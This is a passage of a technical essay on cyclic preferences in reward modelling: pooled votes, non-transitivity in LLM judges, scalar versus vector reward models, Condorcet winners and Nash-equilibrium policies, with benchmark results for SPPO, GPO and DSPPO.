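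Pooling votes across prompts can also hide cycles. Suppose that on half the prompts, 70% of people prefer model A's answer to B's, 70% prefer B's to C's, and 70% prefer C's to A's, while on the other half all three majorities are reversed. Each model wins half its votes against each of the others, so a test on the pooled votes would find no cycle. Yet every prompt has a cycle, and no scalar reward model could match all three majorities on any prompt.

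So we can't infer from a cycle between models, or from the absence of one, whether preferences between answers to the same prompt are cyclic. Pooling over people creates the same problem. If readers with different needs write different prompts, a cycle between models could reflect who wrote which prompts, although the readers of any one answer might largely agree about it. Xing acknowledges that pooling over prompts and annotators could produce the Arena result even without limited attention.

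Arena votes often compare models that differ in overall quality, while answers sampled from one language model are often nearly tied. The two-point misfit in Xing's data would hardly matter for a 70% majority, but it could change the winner when the true split is 51 to 49. Picking the wrong winner usually does little harm when the split is that close.

### Cycles in AI judges

Many preference datasets use labels from language models, which can judge every pair of answers to a prompt at little cost. These labels need separate treatment because a cycle in them may come from the judge rather than from anyone's preferences. Cycles can occur when the judge compares two answers at a time, but not when it rates each answer once on a scale and the dataset derives its pairs from those ratings.

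Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often an LLM judge's preferences are non-transitive on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared the answers of three models in all three pairings. It gave the probability that one answer was better than the other, and the researchers averaged this over four calls, two for each order of the answers. They counted averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

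Under that rule, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 21% to 23%. But most of the patterns the rule counts as non-transitive include a tie, and some of them are consistent with a single score. Suppose a Bradley-Terry judge gives A a 52% chance against B, B a 52% chance against C, and A a 54% chance against C. Three evenly spaced scores produce these probabilities, but the rule turns them into two ties and a win, which it counts as non-transitive.

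When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, so that anything above 50% counted as a win, only true cycles remained. The table shows the percentage of instructions, grouped by how far apart the three models were in overall quality.

| Gap from A to B, gap from B to C | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
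| large, large | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| large, small | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| small, large | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| small, small | 8.4 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, and both judges produced far fewer. GPT-4 Turbo's cycles were most common when all three models were close in quality, with cycles on 23 of the 805 instructions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly all the apparent non-transitivity came from ties. It often favoured an answer because of its position, so averaging its preferences over the two answer orders gave probabilities close to 50%.

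GPT-4 Turbo's cycles are also closely linked to position effects. With three similar models, swapping the order of the answers left its verdicts on all three pairs unchanged for only 217 instructions. One of these (0.5%) had a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588 (3.7%). This doesn't prove that position caused the difference, because verdicts also tend to stay the same after a swap when one answer is clearly better. Position effects and cycles are both more likely when the answers are close in quality, so isolating the effect of position would require comparing instructions where the answers are equally close.

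Xu and colleagues propose that the remaining cycles come from the judge's criteria, which may shift from one pair to the next. One case among 217 is weak evidence for this. A stronger hint comes from a version of the test in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The number of instructions whose verdicts did not depend on the order of the responses rose from 217 to 301, but the number with cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. If position effects were the only cause, cycles should have become rarer. In all but one of the 47, at least one verdict still depended on the order, so the written reasoning may have made the judge more decisive about close comparisons without making it more consistent.

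No majority cycle remained when the researchers compared 20 models by their win rates over all the instructions, averaging both orders. When they instead used one randomly chosen call per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The full set of calls contained no such cycle, so it came from position effects and noise in the single calls.

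Even when no models form a cycle, a judge's preferences can depend on the choice of opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Near-ties would account for some of these changes, since small differences of any kind can reorder nearly tied models. Still, anyone who compares every answer with a single baseline should be aware that the ranking may depend on which baseline they choose.

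Both judges date from 2023, and current ones may behave differently. A single judge also can't reproduce the cycles that arise when individually consistent people disagree with each other, so human majority preferences could be circular more often than GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were.

Bakshi and colleagues came closer to the ideal design in an experiment with four language-model judges. For each of 200 prompts, the judges compared every pair of answers from eight models, in both orders. Each prompt therefore has a complete table of comparisons, covering 56 triples of answers. However, the experiment was designed to study near-copies, and it has only eight verdicts per pair even with the judges pooled. Human raters could fill in the same kind of table for fewer prompts, with many more votes per pair.

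### Is the right order enough?

A defender of scalar reward models can accept the Arena result and argue that it hardly matters. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that a reward model needs only to rank better answers above worse ones, not to reproduce the probability of each preference. Any increasing transformation of the true reward is therefore good enough. They call this property order consistency and show that the Bradley-Terry model has it, and that an ordinary classifier that reads one answer and predicts whether it won its comparison can also have it.

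By this standard, many departures from Bradley-Terry are harmless. Near-copies that get more decisive votes don't change which answer in a pair should get the higher score. The misfit that Xing found in Arena votes could consist entirely of such departures.

The argument assumes that a true reward exists and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the gap in reward is larger. It therefore shows that a scalar model can do without the Bradley-Terry formula, but it can't show that people's preferences have an order, and they have none when majority preferences form a cycle. If the assumption about annotators fails, a Bradley-Terry fit can put the wrong answer first even when the majority is right on every pair, as in Xing's example of raters who overlook some differences more than others.

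Whether order is enough also depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer generates sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order matters. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise its average score, which also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose one version of the model always writes a middling answer, while another writes the best answer half the time and the worst answer otherwise. If the three answers score 0, 2 and 3, the first version averages 2 and the second 1.5. If they score 0, 2 and 6, the first still averages 2 but the second averages 3. The answers are in the same order in both cases, but training would favor different behavior.

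### What success on curated data can show

The best-known practical case for a single score is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs, curated them with human annotators and language models, and trained conventional Bradley-Terry models on the 26 million they kept. At release, they reported the best results on seven reward-model benchmarks. Because these gains came from better data with an ordinary scalar design, they suggest that earlier scalar models made some mistakes that can be avoided while still using a single score.

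But good results after curation can't show that the original preferences had no cycles. Part of the curation checked labels against reward models and kept those that agreed. If three labels form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, a scalar model has to disagree with at least one of them. Removing that label leaves two that a score can fit, and reversing it puts all three in a consistent order. Either way, the filter makes the data transitive, even if most people really did prefer C to A. Giving such labels less weight would have a similar but milder effect.

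A filter of this kind would also remove mistakes, which may be far more common than real cycles. Even when a score generates all the probabilities, one vote per pair can produce a cycle 22% of the time, so most cyclic labels in sparse data may well be noise. Removing them would then bring the data closer to what people prefer. The improved benchmark results fit this explanation, but benchmarks that compare a correct or safe answer with a flawed one contain no cycles, so erasing real cycles would not lower the results.

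If cycles are as rare as they were for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, a single score loses little accuracy on average. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of closely matched models contained 23 cycles in 2,415 comparisons. Even the best order for a triple gets one comparison wrong in each cycle, so the best possible score would get 23 comparisons wrong, or slightly less than 1%. A developer who cares about average accuracy would gain more from fixing ordinary errors, which affect a much larger share of labels. This estimate doesn't cover human groups with stable and opposed tastes, where the share could be higher and the preferences the score gets wrong might all belong to the same people.

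Developers could find out what their filters remove by taking triples in which the filter rejected exactly one label and collecting a few hundred new votes on each of the three pairs. If the new majority reverses the rejected label, that label was probably a mistake. If the new majorities match all three original labels, the filter has removed part of a real cycle.

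## What can be done with preferences that have no single score behind them?

A joint pairwise model may represent a preference cycle perfectly, but a developer still has to use the model to pick an answer or train a language model. Many methods first reduce the comparisons to one number per answer, which can discard what the model learned about the cycle. A developer can instead choose an answer that beats every rival, if one exists, or mix several answers so that no rival is preferred to the mixture more than half the time.

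### Averaging turns comparisons back into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer. A common way to get one from a joint or vector model is to sample several answers to the prompt, compare each with the others, and use its average result as the reward. These averages rank the answers in a single order for a given comparison set.

That order can depend on which rivals are sampled. Suppose again that 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The table shows each answer's average win rate in percent when one answer makes up 70% of the sampled rivals and the other two make up 15% each. An answer wins half the time against a copy of itself.

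| Most common rival | A | B | C | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 37 | 54 | C |
| B | 65 | 50 | 35 | A |
| C | 46 | 63 | 48 | B |

People's preferences are the same in all three rows. If a single score determined the preferences, the choice of rivals could change the averages but not their order, because the answer with the higher score would do better against every rival.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), a training algorithm, averages win probabilities in this way. General Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhang and colleagues propose for use with their vector model, averages log-odds instead. This average is the least-squares score for the sampled answers, so the cyclic component drops out of the rewards. If a sample contains one copy of each answer in a balanced cycle, all three get a reward of zero, and GPO does not train the model to write any of them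 more or less often.

The cycle can still affect training if the algorithm samples new rivals from the current model in each round. When the model mostly writes A, C earns the highest reward and becomes more common. Then B earns the highest reward, followed by A again, so the model may keep cycling through the three answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the models from all rounds still approaches a stable mixture, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover their experiments, because these run for three rounds and test the models individually instead of testing their average.

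### An answer that beats all the others

In the four-answer example from Liu and colleagues, the cycle does not affect which answer is best. Each row of the table shows the percentage of people who prefer that row's answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| B | 49 | – | 51 | 48 |
| C | 54 | 49 | – | 49 |
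| D | 53 | 52 | 51 | – |

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but D beats all three. D is then a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in pairwise comparisons. A developer who needs one answer can choose D and ignore the cycle.

Averaging doesn't always pick D. It does if the three rivals count equally, since D then averages 52% and C 51%. But if A is the only rival, C wins 54% of the time and D 53%. C also comes out ahead if the language model writes A more than 62.5% of the time and the other three answers equally often. Picking C over D would be a small mistake here because the majorities are so narrow.

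A joint model can look for a Condorcet winner without comparing every pair. It goes through the answers one at a time, keeping the winner of each comparison. A Condorcet winner beats every other answer, so if there is one, it must be the last answer kept. The model then checks that answer against the ones it hasn't yet been compared with. For sixteen answers this takes at most 29 comparisons instead of 120, although errors in the model's probabilities could make the search miss a winner whose majorities are narrow.

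A scalar reward model can also put the Condorcet winner first when each pair of answers has at most one label, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. An answer that wins all its comparisons has no label pushing its score down, so the fit ranks it first. When a pair has several labels, they propose replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat.

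Counting only which answer the majority prefers in each pair corrects the ranking in Xing's example, where the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts B first although majorities prefer A to both B and C. A then has two wins, B one and C none. But a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one, so the gaps between scores no longer reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

Xiao and colleagues offer the one-label result as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, where most pairs have a single label. But the result concerns the answer that wins in the collected labels, which may not be the answer most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer A to each of two rivals and each pair gets one label, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. A network also learns from similar prompts, so it may come close to the underlying probabilities even when each pair has one label, and Xing's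 reversal could then return.

### Mixing answers when none beats all the others

In a three-answer cycle, whichever answer a model always writes, most people prefer one of the others. Munos and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a game between two policies, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model writes each possible answer. Each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and the one that people prefer wins. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

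π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. When both players use π*, each wins half the time and neither can gain by switching to another policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

For Condorcet's balanced cycle, with two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, we can find the equilibrium by hand. Suppose a policy writes the answers with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates are

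- 1/2 + (c − b)/6 against an opponent that always writes A
- 1/2 + (a − c)/6 against an opponent that always writes B
- 1/2 + (b − a)/6 against an opponent that always writes C

The three differences add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative, and the corresponding opponent wins more than half the time. The equilibrium policy therefore produces each answer one third of the time.

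If the majorities differ in size, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. If 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the policy produces A 41% of the time, B 18% and C 41%. C has the lowest average win rate when all three answers are equally common, but the policy produces it more than twice as often as B because only C beats A.

Theorem 3.1 of Liu and colleagues shows that, if there are no exact ties, the game has an equilibrium in which the policy always writes one answer if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. That equilibrium is then unique. In the four-answer table, the policy always writes D. Without a Condorcet winner, the policy has to mix at least three answers. If it mixed only two, it would do better by always writing the one that a majority prefers to the other.

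Reaching the equilibrium is harder than defining it. In many algorithms, only the average of all past models converges, so those models have to be stored. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, which trains the model against a blend of its current and initial versions. They prove that the latest model converges without averaging when it can set each answer's probability separately. It converges to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalises models for moving away from the initial one.

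### Do users want a random answer?

Munos and colleagues argue that a policy that mixes its answers can represent a divided population better than one that maximises a reward. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size each have an opinion about only one pair of answers. The first group prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the first group makes up 31.3% of people and the others 34.3% each, a Bradley-Terry model scores A slightly above B and C, so a policy that maximises this score always writes A. The Nash policy writes A and B 34.3% of the time each and C 31.3%. If the first group is instead slightly larger than the others, the reward-maximising policy always writes B, while the Nash policy barely changes.

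The contrast is less sharp in ordinary RLHF, which subtracts a penalty from the average reward. The penalty is a coefficient τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution differs from the starting model's. If the starting model writes the three answers equally often, the reward-trained policy with τ = 0.1 writes A 40% of the time, B 27% and C 33%. With τ = 0.01, the shares are 87%, 2% and 12%. Liu and colleagues analyse the limit as τ approaches zero, so their conclusion that reward-based training collapses onto one answer applies to policies trained with almost no penalty.

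Whether users benefit from the mixing depends on why the preferences are cyclic. The experts, students and beginners rank three explanations in Condorcet's three orders, so any fixed answer gives one group its last choice every time. An equal mixture gives every group its first, second and last choice equally often, which spreads the disappointment more fairly but doesn't reduce it.

If the model can tell from the conversation which group a reader belongs to, it can always give that reader's first choice. This policy would beat the equal mixture in 83% of comparisons, counting identical answers as half a win. The equilibrium guarantees 50% only against policies that can't tell the groups apart. The model needs to randomise here because these readers are pooled, so asking a clarifying question could serve them better.

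There is even less reason to randomise when one person's rule produces the cycle. For the reader who ignores a difference of one factual error, a model at equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, including the one with three errors, even though this reader cares most about accuracy.

Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, especially on questions of opinion. But mixing preserves them only when no Condorcet winner exists. If 51% of people prefer the first of two possible answers, the Nash policy always gives that answer, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. Xiao and colleagues propose a goal called preference matching, which requires the model's output to preserve the ratios in people's preferences where possible. In this example, the model would give the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time. They show that RLHF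 can meet this goal but fails a related one, which requires fairness between subgroups whose pooled preferences may be cyclic.

### What training with vector models has gained

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with rewards from either a Bradley-Terry or a vector model, and tested the results on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models' answers against its own. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The table gives win rates in percent after the third round of training.

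| Preference model and algorithm | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, vectors | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, vectors | Extra length with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 65% |

The vector model had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons. Over the three rounds, it led on raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but on length-controlled win rate in only two, both after the first round. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the third-round results had the same pattern. The policy whose answers were 65% longer also scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, below both its Bradley-Terry counterpart (8.26) and the untrained model (8.03).

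Zhang and colleagues suggest that vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. They also tried adjusting the training objective for length. After one round with the 2B preference models, the length-controlled win rates were almost equal, at 45.6% for vectors and 45.5% for Bradley-Terry. With the same judge, one round of ordinary GPO had reached 55.7% and 53.2%, so the adjustment lowered both results by about 8 to 10 points. It also didn't make the answers shorter.

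The hybrid model, which adds a score to the vectors, has done better. Huang and colleagues report that a policy trained with their 2B version reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o mini was the judge, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the same policy reached 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for a policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model and 42.1% for one trained with the vector model.

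Part of this gain comes from the training algorithm. The Bradley-Terry and vector policies used SPPO, while the best hybrid policy used DSPPO, a version that changes the weights of the score and the vectors from round to round. DSPPO accounts for 1.75 points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, Huang and colleagues report that the best hybrid policy leads the best alternative by 3.2 points, which puts that alternative at 43.6%. The alternative was presumably the hybrid trained with SPPO, since the Bradley-Terry and vector policies scored lower. If so, the hybrid model added 1.5 points over the vector model and DSPPO added the other 3.2.

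With the 8B preference model, DSPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.62% to 41.90% but lowered the raw win rate from 46.30% to 44.79%. Chance could account for the gain, because 41.90% is the best of nine settings on the same benchmark and a win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. On a stronger policy, Gemma 2 9B, the hybrid with DSPPO reached 52.20% and Bradley-Terry with SPPO reached 48.79%, but these two setups differ in both the preference model and the algorithm.

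The DSPPO schedule itself gives a hint about how much the cyclic part contributes. In round t, the log-odds are

(1 + λ/√t) × (difference in scores) + (1 − λ/√t) × (product of vectors)

The best setting was λ = 1, which gives the vectors weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42 in rounds one, two and three, and the score weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58. With λ = −1, which swaps the two sets of weights, the length-controlled win rate fell to 38.66%. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of learning the general ranking before the finer, cyclic preferences. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that most of the gain comes from the score and training goes better when the vectors have little influence. Training one policy on the hybrid's score alone, with the same weights, would help distinguish the two explanations.

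AlpacaEval is also a poor test of a Nash policy's benefit, because it compares every model with the same opponent. In the balanced cycle, a policy that always writes C wins 67% of the time against an opponent that always writes A, while the Nash policy wins 50%. The Nash policy's advantage is that no opponent can beat it more than half the time. To measure that, researchers would have to train a new opponent against each finished policy and see how often people prefer the opponent's answers.
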